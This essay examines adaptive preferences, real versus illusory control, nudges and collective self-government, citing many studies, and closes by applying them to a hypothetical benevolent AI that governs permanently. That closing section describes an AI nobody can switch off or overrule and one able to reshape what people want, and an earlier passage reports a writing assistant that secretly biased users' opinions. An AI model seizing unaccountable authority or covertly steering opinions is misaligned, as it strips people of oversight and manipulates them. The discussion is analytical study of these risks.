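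In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in southern India who lacked reliable clean water but were not angry about their situation. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their conditions, they began to demand water, electricity and health care. Nussbaum argues that governments should judge people's lives by what they can do and be, and her list of essential capabilities includes taking part in political choices. On this view, someone with no say in their government lacks something important, however satisfied they are.

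These examples involve hunger, illness and poverty, which are bad for people on almost any theory of wellbeing. It is more controversial to claim that having no say is bad for a well-fed person who does not want one.

### Who can judge a contented person's life

The philosopher Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), accepts that some preferences are adaptive but warns against assuming that deprived people cannot think for themselves. A woman who values her freedom may still obey a domineering husband because her children need somewhere to live. She has made the best of bad options, and an outsider who calls her preference adaptive has misunderstood her. Khader argues that outsiders should talk to her before deciding what she wants, and involve her in any attempt to improve her life.

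Disabled people have particular reason to distrust outsiders' judgements. Many healthy people expect life with locked-in syndrome to be unbearable. *Precedent Autonomy* cites a survey by Jacob Gipson and colleagues in which 35.8 per cent of healthy people said they would want doctors to withdraw treatment, and another 38.9 per cent were unsure. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reviewed 13 studies and found that carers and health professionals tended to rate patients' wellbeing lower than the patients did. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* attributes such errors to healthy people focusing on the worst aspects of a disability and failing to foresee that they would adapt. But in the studies that Yoshiki and colleagues reviewed, between 27 and 68 per cent of patients had thought about suicide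 or euthanasia.

Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who is herself disabled, argues that if outsiders attribute every disabled person's report of a good life to adaptive preferences, nothing disabled people say could count as evidence that disability is compatible with a good life. The same reasoning would let people dismiss the contentment of any group they pitied.

Barnes's argument is a good reason to take contented prisoners and care-home residents seriously, but their situation differs from disability because other people took away their freedom and could give it back. Those people also benefit if residents stop complaining, and they can reward residents for saying they are happy.

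### A resident who no longer wants to leave

Suppose George, who is 68, has lived for 15 years in a comfortable residential home that he can't leave without permission. A court sent him there after a breakdown from which he has long since recovered. For the first few years he asked every week to go home. Now he gardens, plays cards and says he has no wish to leave. He rates his life at 8 out of 10, as he did before he arrived.

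Hedonists think how well a life goes depends only on how pleasant or unpleasant it feels, so they would say George is as well off now as he used to be if he feels as good. They would still count the bad years. If his rating fell to 4 in the first year and then rose by a point a year, he lost 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 points before he recovered, and nothing that happens later cancels that loss. They would also ask about his daily mood, because a bored man with low expectations may say he is satisfied. And George might be even happier somewhere else.

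On a desire-based account, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. George wants to stay and can, so the simplest version implies that nothing is wrong with his present life. It also implies that the home could have made him better off just by wearing down his wish to leave. Many desire theorists therefore count only what he would want if he were well informed and thinking clearly. If George would want a flat of his own after seeing what it was like, he is worse off than he believes. Desire theorists also have to decide whether his years of wanting to leave still count against the home now that he wants to stay.

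On an objective account, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. These might include friendship, achievement and running one's own life. George has friends and a garden but not much say over his life, so he has lost something valuable even if he never misses it. It doesn't follow that anyone should make him leave, because most objective accounts also count enjoyment as good, and he might be lonely outside.

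Objective theorists have to explain why George should accept their list. In the comments on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's article, its author argues that people can adapt to terrible circumstances and so lead very bad lives without being unhappy. A reader objects that this is circular, because it assumes that a life can be bad without feeling bad. The objection is fair, but hedonists also have to defend their claim that only experience matters. Better surveys could establish how George feels and what he wants, but could not settle this disagreement.

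### Testing a contented person's preference

Staff could still help judge how much weight George's preference deserves by telling him what he is entitled to, what a flat would cost and what help he could get. They could also explain how people stop wanting what they can't have, and ask whether he thinks this happened to him. If he still wants to stay, his preference does not depend on ignorance of these things.

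Giving George a real alternative would be a stronger test of his preference. Elster argued that if someone is free either to do something or not to do it, their wish to do it can't result from having no choice. George could spend three months in a flat while the home kept his room, and then choose. People can change their minds once they have tried living elsewhere, as many reluctant patients seem to have done when the London asylums closed.

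He could make a sincere and well-informed decision to return even if the confinement had harmed him. Institutionalization may have left him unable to manage alone, and that may be partly why the home is now the best place for him.

The people who run the home can also distort the results, because they decide what George hears about life outside, which flat he sees and how they treat him if he asks to go. An independent adviser could reduce this problem. But if George has nowhere else to live, he can't take the strongest test, and no one, including George, can be sure that he would choose to stay.

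## Real choice, apparent choice and letting others decide

Staff at George's home could let him choose a flat but decide which flats he saw. He might feel that he had chosen freely even though the staff had largely determined the result. If people benefit from control mainly because they believe they have it, an authority could encourage that belief and keep the power for itself.

### The button that nobody pressed

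In Glass and Singer's noise experiments, having a button that would stop the noise helped people, even though most never pressed it. Klein, Faraday and Quigley (2004), in *Gender Differences in Biobehavioral Aftereffects of Stress on Eating*, explain that people soon got used to the noise and that the harm appeared only after it stopped. Singer and Glass, in *Stress and the Family*, add that people without a button were less willing to do favours afterwards, while those with one showed almost no after-effects.

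However, the button worked, so people who never pressed it had as much control (the same ΔP) as people who pressed it every time. The experiments are evidence that people can benefit from real control without using it, but not that merely apparent control helps.

In separate experiments, Carr (1985), in *The effects of actual and potential stressor control*, tested control that people used and control that they had but did not use. In both, a comparison group had no control but heard the same bursts of noise and knew as much about when to expect them. People with control showed fewer bodily signs of stress while they waited for the noise, but they did not reliably report feeling less stressed or react less to the noise itself.

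### Control that people only think they have

A false belief in control can also help, at least briefly. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air containing extra carbon dioxide, which can make them very anxious. Some had a dial that they believed would reduce the carbon dioxide. It did nothing, but these patients had fewer panic symptoms and felt less anxious than the others.

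In 1975 Ellen Langer argued that people easily acquire such beliefs. She sold office workers one-dollar lottery tickets with pictures of football players on them. Twenty-seven people chose their ticket and 26 took the one the experimenter gave them. When the experimenter later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96. In another experiment, some people learned the three numbers on their ticket over several days and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to exchange everyone's ticket for one in a lottery with better odds. Sixty-four per cent of those who had learned their numbers gradually kept the original ticket, compared with 32 per cent of the others.

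People might value a lottery ticket they chose because they like the player on it or expect to regret selling it if it wins, rather than because they think it is more likely to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, therefore ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, participants had 50 cents to bet on a number from one to six. When every number had a 35 per cent chance of winning, people bet 18 cents on average whether or not they had chosen their number. When the chances ranged from 10 to 60 per cent, people who could choose bet 25 cents and those who could not bet 20 cents, because choosers could pick the number most likely to win.

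The experiments with chocolates are more relevant to wellbeing. Some students picked one of four chocolates that looked the same and, unknown to them, had the same flavour. They enjoyed it no more than students who had no choice (7.11 against 7.00 out of 9). But other participants who imagined choosing from chocolates with labelled flavours expected to enjoy theirs much more than people who imagined getting one at random (7.84 against 6.04). Ly and colleagues describe a similar finding, that people want a free choice more when the options' outcomes differ more.

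In some of the experiments, people who chose a box rated it slightly more likely to contain a prize. Klusowski and colleagues found that choosing had not created this belief, because a minority of participants already thought one box was luckier and picked it. Clark and Wohl reply that choice is only one of several things that can contribute to an illusion of control. Langer suggested that early success can also contribute, and FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a register of replications, lists an online study that confirmed this effect but found it smaller than expected.

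Giving people many trivial choices is therefore unlikely to make them feel much more in control. People seem to need some reason to think their actions matter before they have an illusion of control, and designers can supply one. Some slot machines have a button for stopping the reels, although the machine settles the result as soon as they start to spin. Clark and Wohl report that many gamblers still feel responsible for a win after pressing it. People with stronger illusions of control are more likely to have gambling problems, so they may be losing money to whoever designed the illusion.

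### When the illusion fails

Ruth lives in a care home and thinks she gets fish on Fridays because she ticks it on her menu card. She can keep believing this as long as she wants fish. When she ticks chicken and gets fish, she has her first evidence that nobody reads the cards.

Collins, Baum and Singer's *Aftereffects Associated with One or Two Stressors* comes closest to testing what happens when people find that the control they were promised does not work. Participants did mental arithmetic while a loud noise, sometimes with a flashing light, came on 18 times for eight seconds each. Some knew a sequence of keys that would stop it. Others were told that such a sequence existed when it did not, so they kept trying and failing. Afterwards, the misled group found fewer of the mistakes in a proofreading task than the group with a working sequence (49 per cent against 60 per cent) and spent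 about half as long on a puzzle. Their adrenaline had also risen more.

So a promise of control gives little protection once people have tested it and found it false. But the experiment had no group that knew from the start that it could not stop the noise, so we cannot tell whether the false promise did additional harm. Participants who could stop the noise but not the light did about as well afterwards as those who could stop both, which suggests that a little real control may help more than a false promise of complete control.

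Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm argued in 1975 that people who expect control and fail to get it first become angry and try harder, and become helpless only after repeated failure. If they are right, people who discovered that their control was an illusion would first protest. But experiments of this kind last under an hour, so they can't show how people would react to learning that their choices had been meaningless for years.

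### Defaults and the feeling of being free

An authority can also influence people's choices by changing how it arranges and presents genuine options, which is called choice architecture. The best-known tool is the default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. For example, more employees join a pension scheme if their employer enrols them automatically and lets them opt out. Economists and psychologists call such a change a nudge if it influences choices without removing options or changing the financial incentives.

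Critics say nudges undermine autonomy because people may not notice them or, if they did, would not think them relevant to the decision. Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021), in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, tested whether nudged people feel less autonomous. They asked people taking a short online survey whether they would do a version that was five minutes longer for no extra pay. When neither answer was preselected, 45 per cent agreed, compared with 61 per cent when the longer version was preselected. Both groups then rated statements such as "I feel that my choice is definitely an expression of myself", and reported feeling equally autonomous.

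This result is weaker than it looks, because most people in the default group would have given the same answer without the default. The default changed the answers of about 16 people in 100. If each of them had felt half a point less autonomous on the five-point scale, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.08 points, and a study with about 150 people in each group would probably have missed the difference.

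In a larger experiment, Wachner and colleagues also told some people what the default was for and how it worked. These people felt no less autonomous than the others, but the default had no reliable effect this time, so they had little influence to resent. A separate group, who only imagined the situation, expected to feel less autonomous with an explained default (3.69) than with no default (3.90). In the same team's earlier experiments, reported in *And How Would That Make You Feel?* (2020), people expected defaults to reduce their autonomy but did not expect the same from being told what most others had chosen.

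Patrik Michaelsen, Lars-Olof Johansson and Martin Hedesström reported similar results in 2021. Defaults led people to make more generous choices without making them feel less autonomous, even when the researchers disclosed the default or real money was at stake. But with money involved, people saw the default as a slightly greater threat to their freedom.

*Defaults at Work* (2025) reports that telling people about a default doesn't usually stop it from working, but that nobody had tested this in a real workplace. One reason may be that people treat a default as advice. The review *Nudgeability* describes experiments in which a preselected set of university courses was more popular when students knew that the university administration had selected it. People may also object less to influence they know about. *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices*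 found that shoppers were considerably more willing to accept a ready-filled online grocery basket if the shop told them about it.

AI systems can influence opinions as well as choices. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that secretly favoured one side. The assistant changed what people wrote and the opinions they gave afterwards, and most of them did not notice its bias. In later experiments, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people about the bias did not prevent the change in their opinions. Disclosure may therefore protect people less than it seems to, because they can know that an influence exists without recognizing its effect on their own views.

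### Feeling free, having options and setting the options

People who feel autonomous may still have few options and no say in what the options are. In the first of Wachner and colleagues' experiments with a real default, the researchers alone chose the two options everyone had and which one to preselect. Participants rated their autonomy 3.8 out of 5 on average. The choice was fake, because everyone got the same survey whatever they answered. The researchers revealed this at the end but did not ask participants to rate their autonomy again, so the experiment did not measure how discovering that a choice was fake affects people's sense of autonomy.

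The number of options can also change without changing who has power. If a care-home manager adds ten desserts to the menu, residents have more to choose from but no more say over what the kitchen serves. In another home, the residents might vote for a set lunch with no choice of dishes. They have fewer options than the first group but more power, because they can vote to change the menu. An experiment that measures how free people feel when they pick from a menu can't detect this difference.

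### What people will pay to decide for themselves

Economic experiments provide evidence that people want real authority as well as good results. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) let people either make a decision that affected their own and a partner's earnings or leave it to the partner. The researchers found the point at which each person was equally willing to do either, then offered the same people lotteries with the same chances and payments but no decision to make.

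If a woman is equally willing to decide or to delegate, but later values the lottery that matches deciding at £10 and the one that matches delegating at £11.50, she was willing to give up £1.50 to decide for herself. A large majority of participants placed some extra value on deciding for themselves. Their willingness to give up money is better evidence than a questionnaire answer, but the sums were small, the setting was a laboratory, and people can want something that doesn't make them happier.

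*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) used experiments in France and Japan to examine why people value control. People in both countries valued it for its own sake. The only significant motive was self-reliance, the wish for results to depend on one's own choices. Wanting power over others or freedom from their interference did not explain the preference. A fake choice can satisfy the wish for self-reliance only while the person believes the choice is real.

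### Decisions that people may be better off not making

In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) compared nine interviews with American parents and ten with French parents whose babies had died after a decision to limit life support. The American parents had made the decision themselves, while doctors had made it for the French parents. Several American parents blamed themselves, and one said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." None of the French parents mentioned guilt, and most seemed less distressed. But most of the Americans seemed satisfied to have taken part, while some French parents were upset that nobody had asked them. Parents in both countries wanted full information.

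The parents' part in the decision may not explain the difference in their grief, because American parents dealt with more changes of staff and French parents seemed to trust their doctors more. Orfali and Gordon's *Autonomy Gone Awry* describes the larger study that the interviews came from. That study also found that French parents coped better, but their part in the decision may not explain that difference either.

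Botti and colleagues therefore asked American students to imagine being the parent, and randomly decided who would make the choice. The students then rated their negative feelings from 1 to 9:

| Who decided to end treatment | Average negative feeling |
|---|---|
| The parent | 7.35 |
| Doctors, after explaining the alternative | 6.61 |
| Doctors, without mentioning the alternative | 7.53 |

Students who imagined being the parents of a dying baby felt better when doctors made the decision, but only if the doctors told them about the alternative. Those who had to choose strongly disliked it, yet they were less willing to give up the choice than the others were to take it on. In a further experiment, the doctors told some of the participants who had to choose that nothing else could be done. These participants felt no worse than those whose doctors decided. A clear recommendation may therefore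 relieve people of much of the burden and still leave them the final say. However, imagining a dying baby is very different from having one, and the groups' ratings differed by less than a point.

Secret steering could deny people this relief. If doctors had quietly steered a mother towards ending treatment, she would believe the decision was hers and could blame herself for it. Choosing to let someone else decide is also different from never having the choice, because a patient who asks her doctor to decide has picked someone she trusts and can usually change her mind.

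### How long hidden steering could work

Hidden steering can preserve felt autonomy for the few minutes that an experiment lasts. How long it could continue probably depends on the method. Suppose an authority ignores what a woman chooses and gives her what it predicted she would choose, and its predictions are right 99 per cent of the time. The chance that she gets what she chose 30 times in a row is 74 per cent (0.99³⁰), and over 365 choices it is under 3 per cent. She might excuse one mistake, but over the years she would have many chances to notice the steering.

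The influence of defaults could stay hidden for much longer because people do get the option they pick. To notice it, the woman would have to know what she would have picked if the options had been presented differently. People can hardly ever know this about themselves, although researchers can detect the influence by comparing groups. An authority that also shaped what she wanted would be even harder to detect.

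If someone never finds out that her choice was steered, asking her how free she felt might not reveal all the harm. Singer and Glass report that people exposed to mild, unpredictable noise did not say it bothered them but still did worse afterwards. No one has shown that hidden steering has a similar effect, but few studies have looked beyond how people feel immediately after a choice.

Hidden steering would also remove much of what makes control useful. A resident with a disconnected emergency cord may feel as safe as one whose cord works, but no one will come when she falls. Without options that really differ, a person can't choose what suits her and depends on the authority to guess correctly. If the authority starts to guess badly or serve its own interests, she can't correct it and may not know that anything is wrong.

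## Losing collective self-government while keeping daily choice

Ruth decides when to get up and what to wear, but the company that owns her care home could close it next year without asking any of the residents. Similarly, the people of a town may choose their own work, meals and friends while officials elsewhere decide whether to shut the school or sell the land around them. People would lose collective power over such decisions if they gradually lost influence to AI. Most research on control can't show whether that loss matters, because it measures what one person can decide about her own life. Even the national surveys of personal freedom measure individual choice.

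The evidence comes from comparing communities that have more self-government with those that have less, and from comparing countries before and after a regime change.

### Youth suicide in British Columbia

Canadian governments suppressed the languages of the First Nations, who are among the country's Indigenous peoples, and in the 1960s removed many of their children from their parents. Some First Nations communities, officially called bands, have since won back control of their own affairs. *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (Chandler and Lalonde, 1998) compared suicide rates among people aged 15 to 24 in 196 bands in British Columbia over five years. The rate among young Indigenous people was 108 per 100,000 a year, compared with 24 among all young people in the province, but 111 of the bands had no youth suicides.

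Chandler and Lalonde based their explanation for the difference on earlier interviews, in which most suicidal teenagers could not explain what made them the same person over time. They thought such teenagers had lost their stake in their own future, and that a community with cultural continuity, meaning a connection to its past and future, might protect its young people from this loss. They looked for six signs of cultural continuity in official records: an early claim to traditional lands, substantial self-government, control of schools, control of health services, control of police and fire services, and a building for cultural activities.

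Self-government was associated with the largest difference in youth suicide rates, which were 18.2 per 100,000 in self-governing bands and 121.0 in the others. Each of the other five signs was also associated with a lower rate. Bands with none of the six signs had a rate of 137.5, and bands with all six had no youth suicides.

These rates depend on very few deaths. Only 2,201 of the 17,902 young people lived in self-governing bands, so a rate of 18.2 means two deaths in five years. At the average rate for young Indigenous people in the province, there would have been about 12. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance if each suicide were independent, but suicides were heavily concentrated in a few bands. One cluster of deaths in a self-governing band could have closed much of the gap.

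Chandler and Lalonde repeated their study with deaths from 1993 to 2000. In *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*, they report that all six signs were again associated with lower suicide rates. The bands with no youth suicides and the bands with many were largely the same as in the first study, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out some other lasting difference between the bands.

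Poverty seems to explain little of the difference in suicide between bands. Chandler and Lalonde ranked the bands on an index that included unemployment, crowding and education, and its correlation with suicide was 0.11, which was not statistically significant. Nearly all the bands were poor, though, so the index mostly separated poor communities from very poor ones.

Power and culture are harder to separate. Five of the six signs are about who owns or runs something. *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* suggests that they may partly measure local autonomy, and *Trends in Adolescent Suicide by Method in the US, 1999-2020* counts the same five as signs of advocacy and empowerment. The sign closest to culture alone, having a cultural building, was associated with one of the smallest differences (99.4 against 128.7), which favours power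 as the explanation. But every self-governing band also had a long history of land claims, and all but one had a cultural building, so the effect of self-government alone is unknown.

Self-government may also be a result of a community's health. A band whose families are coping well can spare people to negotiate with the government for years, and officials may be more willing to hand services over to it. In their second study, Chandler and Lalonde found that suicide rates tended to be higher in bands where more children had been removed from their parents, though the correlation was weak (0.18). Comparisons of self-governing bands with others don't adjust for past violence or lost land, so the least damaged bands may have been both better organized and safer. Chandler and Lalonde accept that the link may not be causal, and *The RISC research project*, a study of injuries in the same province,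 describes it as not causal.

Even if self-government did prevent suicides, it did so in communities recovering from dispossession. People who lost their say in government but kept their land, language and families might react differently.

### Voting rights in Switzerland

The effect of collective self-government is much easier to isolate in Switzerland. The country is rich and peaceful, and its 26 cantons differ in how much their citizens can decide directly, but none has recently lost its land or language. Citizens in every canton can call a vote to propose a law or block one, but some cantons make this easier, for example by requiring fewer signatures.

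The economists Frey and Stutzer (1999), in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, scored the cantons from 1 to 6 on these rights and compared the scores with the life satisfaction of more than 6,000 residents. About 29 per cent of residents said they were completely satisfied. After adjusting for income, age, employment and other differences, each extra point on the index raised that share by 2.8 percentage points, about as much as moving from the lowest income group to the next one up. Unemployment lowered the share by 21 percentage points.

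People might be happier in these cantons because they get better government or because they value having a say. Frey and Stutzer call the second benefit procedural utility, the value people get from how a decision is made, apart from what is decided. For example, someone on the losing side of a referendum on a new road may still be glad to have had a vote.

They separated the two benefits by comparing Swiss citizens with foreign residents, who use the same roads and schools but generally can't vote. An extra point on the index raised the share of completely satisfied people by 3.4 percentage points among Swiss citizens and 1.0 among foreigners. In *Beyond Outcomes*, Frey and Stutzer (2004) later attributed about two-thirds of the benefit of stronger voting rights to procedural utility. They found no sign that higher turnout made people more satisfied, so the benefit seemed to come from having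 the right to vote, whether or not people used it.

The two-thirds figure depends on foreigners gaining as much from good government as citizens do. If Swiss voters use referendums to get the services that Swiss families want, foreigners will also gain less from the results. The 1999 analysis included only 743 foreigners, and in a direct test, the difference between them and citizens was not statistically significant even at the loosest threshold Frey and Stutzer used.

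Language may also confound the comparison, because French- and Italian-speaking cantons tend to have weaker voting rights and their residents may answer questions about happiness differently from German speakers. Frey and Stutzer still found a benefit after adjusting for language. In *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008) used newer data and found no robust benefit. They also found no effect within language groups, a comparison that largely avoids the language problem.

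Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, similarly found no substantial positive effect of direct democracy on life satisfaction in a 2006 survey of 5,565 people. This held in all 12 of their models, which tested two measures of direct democracy (the strength of citizens' rights and the number of ballots held) with six combinations of adjustments for language, religion and cantonal finances. People in cantons that held more ballots tended to be more satisfied with how democracy worked, but satisfaction with democracy had a correlation of only 0.09 with life satisfaction. Stadelmann-Steffen told Swissinfo that politics is secondary in most people's lives.

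Foreigners in that survey were about half a point more satisfied with Swiss democracy than citizens were, although most of the foreigners could not vote. They may have been comparing it with the government of the country they had left.

The later studies cast doubt on whether extra referendums make people happier. They can't show what happens when people lose all collective power, because citizens in every Swiss canton also elect their own parliament and government.

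### When countries change regime

Changes of regime involve a much larger gain or loss of power. *Impact of Episodes of Regime Transformation on Subjective Well-Being* (Prati, 2024) used surveys from 166 countries between 2005 and 2021, a period that included 22 transitions from democracy to autocracy and 18 in the other direction. The study compared wellbeing before and after each transition with wellbeing in countries without one, and adjusted for national income.

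Neither a turn to autocracy nor a turn to democracy had a clear effect. A year after a turn to autocracy, people's average life rating on a scale from 0 to 10 was 0.02 points higher than expected, and after four years it was 0.16 points lower. Three of Prati's 66 estimates for the years from a transition onwards were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. Life ratings were higher three years after a country became democratic, and positive feelings were less common after five and seven years.

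The study covers so few transitions that it could have missed a real effect. The confidence interval for the fourth year of autocracy runs from a fall of 0.59 points to a rise of 0.27. People may also be afraid to tell an interviewer they are unhappy under a new autocracy, and a national average can stay the same while the people the new rulers persecute suffer badly. But poverty and violence are poor explanations for the lack of a visible decline, since both would normally make an authoritarian turn look worse.

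Poverty distorted the evidence on democracy and wellbeing from the 1990s. Prati cites research by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who found that wellbeing fell in many formerly communist countries as they became democratic. Their economies were collapsing at the same time, and people were losing jobs and savings. The countries that moved towards democracy in the early 1990s had also been among the least happy beforehand. Comparing happiness in democracies and autocracies is therefore weak evidence of how either system affects people.

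Evidence on gradual democratic decline is still limited. In early results, Bromo and Pacek's *Democratic Backsliding and Subjective Well-Being* found that life satisfaction tended to be lower where democracy had weakened.

Whether people believe they live in a democracy may matter more. In *The Impact of Democracy on People's Well-Being through Enhanced Autonomy*, Waterschoot and Ryan (2026) found across three sets of international surveys that people who thought their country was democratic tended to feel more autonomous and have higher wellbeing. Those beliefs only partly matched experts' scores for the same countries. PsyPost's *How perceiving your country as democratic boosts mental health* adds that perceived democracy, autonomy and wellbeing also tended to rise as a country's democracy score improved.

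As in other self-determination research, people's moods may have affected all their answers, so these surveys can't establish that believing their country is democratic makes people happier. If it does, a government that ignored voters could still produce some of that happiness by appearing democratic, at least until voters realized they were being ignored.

### How much one vote can do

A strong objection to treating any of this as evidence about control is that one vote almost never changes a result, so a citizen has hardly more control over an election than a foreigner who can't vote. Frey and Stutzer acknowledge that a voter's expected influence is close to nil. If citizens still benefit from the right to vote, control in the contingency sense can't be the reason.

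Another possible explanation is status. The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argue that people care about fair procedures partly because they take fair treatment as a sign of good standing in their group. The right to vote marks someone as a full member even if she never uses it, which would fit the finding that rights mattered and turnout did not. Status could also explain why the gap in life satisfaction between citizens and foreigners was wider in cantons with strong voting rights (0.80 points) than in those with weak ones (0.55), since being left out may hurt more when neighbours vote often.

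Trust and belonging are also possible explanations. Waterschoot and Ryan point out that a vote may give people no sense of having a say if they distrust the count or dislike all the options, and that someone who shares an undemocratic government's aims may not feel oppressed by it. In British Columbia, young people may have benefited from growing up among adults who were working together, regardless of what powers their band had won.

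A group can have a great deal of control even when each member has almost none. Suppose a village of 500 people runs its own clinic. Together the villagers can remove a doctor who ignores patients, though none of them could do it alone, and the doctor knows this. If a distant ministry takes over the clinic, the villagers can only complain. They may be just as happy the following year, because the doctor is the same. The harm comes later, if the service gets worse and they have no way to fix it. Surveys taken within a few years of a change in power could easily miss this harm.

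None of these studies compared communities that make their own decisions with communities whose rulers consult them and treat them with respect but keep the final say, so they cannot show whether status and trust are enough. It might also be hard to take power from people without lowering their status, because telling them that others must decide for them is a judgement about their competence. Some of the Irish wards felt ashamed that a court made their decisions, even though it was supposed to be protecting them.

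## How far the evidence applies to a future managed by AI

Suppose that a benevolent AI system governs every town, including Lena's, and that it stays benevolent. It keeps her safe, treats her illnesses and makes sure she has company. She chooses her home, meals, friends and pastimes. She can complain about the AI's rules, and it sometimes changes them, but no election or court can overrule it, and nobody can switch it off. Lena then controls much of her daily life but has no control over the rules she lives under.

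This is the most favourable form of AI custody, and some people in the AI industry would welcome something like it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a vision known in San Francisco as "handover", in which people live in comfort but no longer decide where their civilisation is going. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" once people were satisfied that its values were sound. But *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports a lecture in which Ball said that people in the industry agree about this future because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good.

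Nobody has lived as Lena does, so predictions about her have to come from people whose lives resemble hers only in part.

### How Lena's life differs from those already studied

Lena has competent care, company and things to do, so she should fare much better than most asylum patients did.

Lena also lives under the same rules as everyone she knows, whereas Patricia, the Irish ward, resented being unable to make mistakes as other people her age could. Research on unemployment suggests that this difference matters. In 2003 the economist Andrew Clark reported that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy when more of the people around them were also out of work. In 2014 Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. They still had no job, but nobody expected them to have one. If losing power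 hurts partly because it sets a person apart, it should hurt Lena less than it hurt Patricia.

Having no outside world to return to could help or harm Lena. In a 2002 study, Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert let photography students keep one of two prints they had made. Students who could not change their minds later liked their print more than those who could. People may similarly find it easier to accept a government they can't escape. But unlike a nun who loses her faith and can leave her convent, Lena would have nowhere to go if she came to hate her life. Having no way out might therefore make most people a little more content and a minority much more miserable.

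People who grow up under AI custody will not remember losing control, so the first generation may suffer most, much as Schulz's retirement-home residents declined after losing visits they had controlled or predicted. Young monkeys that had never controlled their treats were also anxious, which is a reason for caution, but Lena's children would control their toys, games and treats.

The scale of Lena's loss is a reason to expect more harm than the studies found. Most studies of well-treated adults covered partial or temporary losses, such as a few extra months of compulsory psychiatric treatment, whereas hers is permanent and covers every collective decision. A small effect might fade as she gets used to the loss, or build up over sixty years.

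All these predictions are harder to check if the AI can shape what people want. A prison governor can punish complaints but can't easily make prisoners love the prison. An AI that talks to Lena every day, chooses what she reads and knows what persuades her might be able to make her love the life it manages for her. Her satisfaction would then rise, but it could reflect an adaptive preference that the AI had produced. High ratings in a survey of her town would therefore be weaker evidence of wellbeing than the same ratings from a care home, where relatives and inspectors can offer another view.

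### What each mechanism predicts

The table applies the main psychological explanations to Lena. The confidence ratings are judgements about how consistent the evidence is and how closely the people studied resemble her.

| Mechanism | Prediction under AI custody | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learned control | Little passivity or fear while life goes well | Moderate |
| Protection from mastering difficulties | Worse coping with bereavement or other losses if the AI removes every earlier challenge | Low |
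| Need for autonomy | Little harm to people who endorse the arrangement, distress for those who feel pressured | Moderate on the direction, low on how many people would endorse it |
| Need for competence | Harm if nothing people do seems to matter, little if they have challenges they care about | Low |
| Anger at a lost freedom | Resentment in the first generation, much less in people born later | Moderate |
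| Adaptation and secondary control | Mood recovers at least partly within a few years | Moderate |
| Status | Less shame than under guardianship, though people may feel inferior to the AI | Low |
| Procedural utility | At most a small fall in life satisfaction from having no vote | Low |
| Loss of unused skills | People become less able to govern themselves, with little effect on mood unless the AI fails | Moderate |

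None of these mechanisms predicts that most people in Lena's position would be miserable. The predictions also depend on how the AI behaves, for example on whether it leaves people real problems to solve or treats their complaints as symptoms.

### Workers whose manager is software

Algorithmic management, in which software assigns, monitors or assesses work, already gives machines some authority over adults. *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (Müller, Danailova and colleagues, 2026) used a 2022 telephone survey of 27,242 European workers. Workers reported whether their employers used digital devices to monitor them, to allocate their tasks or shifts automatically, or to have third parties rate their performance. Each additional function was associated with 6 to 11 per cent higher odds of health problems such as fatigue and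 headaches.

Each additional function raised the odds of stress, depression or anxiety by 6 per cent. If 28 in every 100 workers with none of the three functions had these problems, about 32 in every 100 with all three would. By comparison, each additional ordinary stressor, such as bullying or time pressure, raised the odds by 85 per cent.

The 6 per cent may understate the harm, because Müller and colleagues adjusted for lack of autonomy, which may be one of the ways the software does harm. But the survey questioned people only once, and workers who feel ill may be more likely to notice that their employer is watching them. The questions also don't distinguish software that makes decisions from a human manager who reads a screen.

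Monitoring was the only function associated with all five health problems studied. This is a bad sign for AI custody, since an AI would probably have to watch people closely to keep them safe.

Using a newer survey of all 27 EU countries, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) linked algorithmic management with less autonomy, less freedom to take breaks and more stress. Workers had the least discretion where software set the method or pace of their tasks. The links varied a good deal between practices and countries, so the use of software to manage people may matter less than what it requires them to do.

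Platform work, such as delivering meals through an app, is closer to Lena's situation, in which she has daily choices but no power. Couriers can often choose their hours, but the platform sets the pay, assigns jobs and runs the ratings. *Algorithmic Management and Gig-Worker Sentiment over Time*, a review, concludes that this formal flexibility doesn't necessarily give workers real autonomy. *The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health* attributes part of the link between algorithmic management and poor health to frustrated autonomy, as self-determination theory would predict. However, *Algorithmic management and gig workers' workplace wellbeing* argues that the software can also help, for example by leaving couriers free to concentrate on finding better routes.

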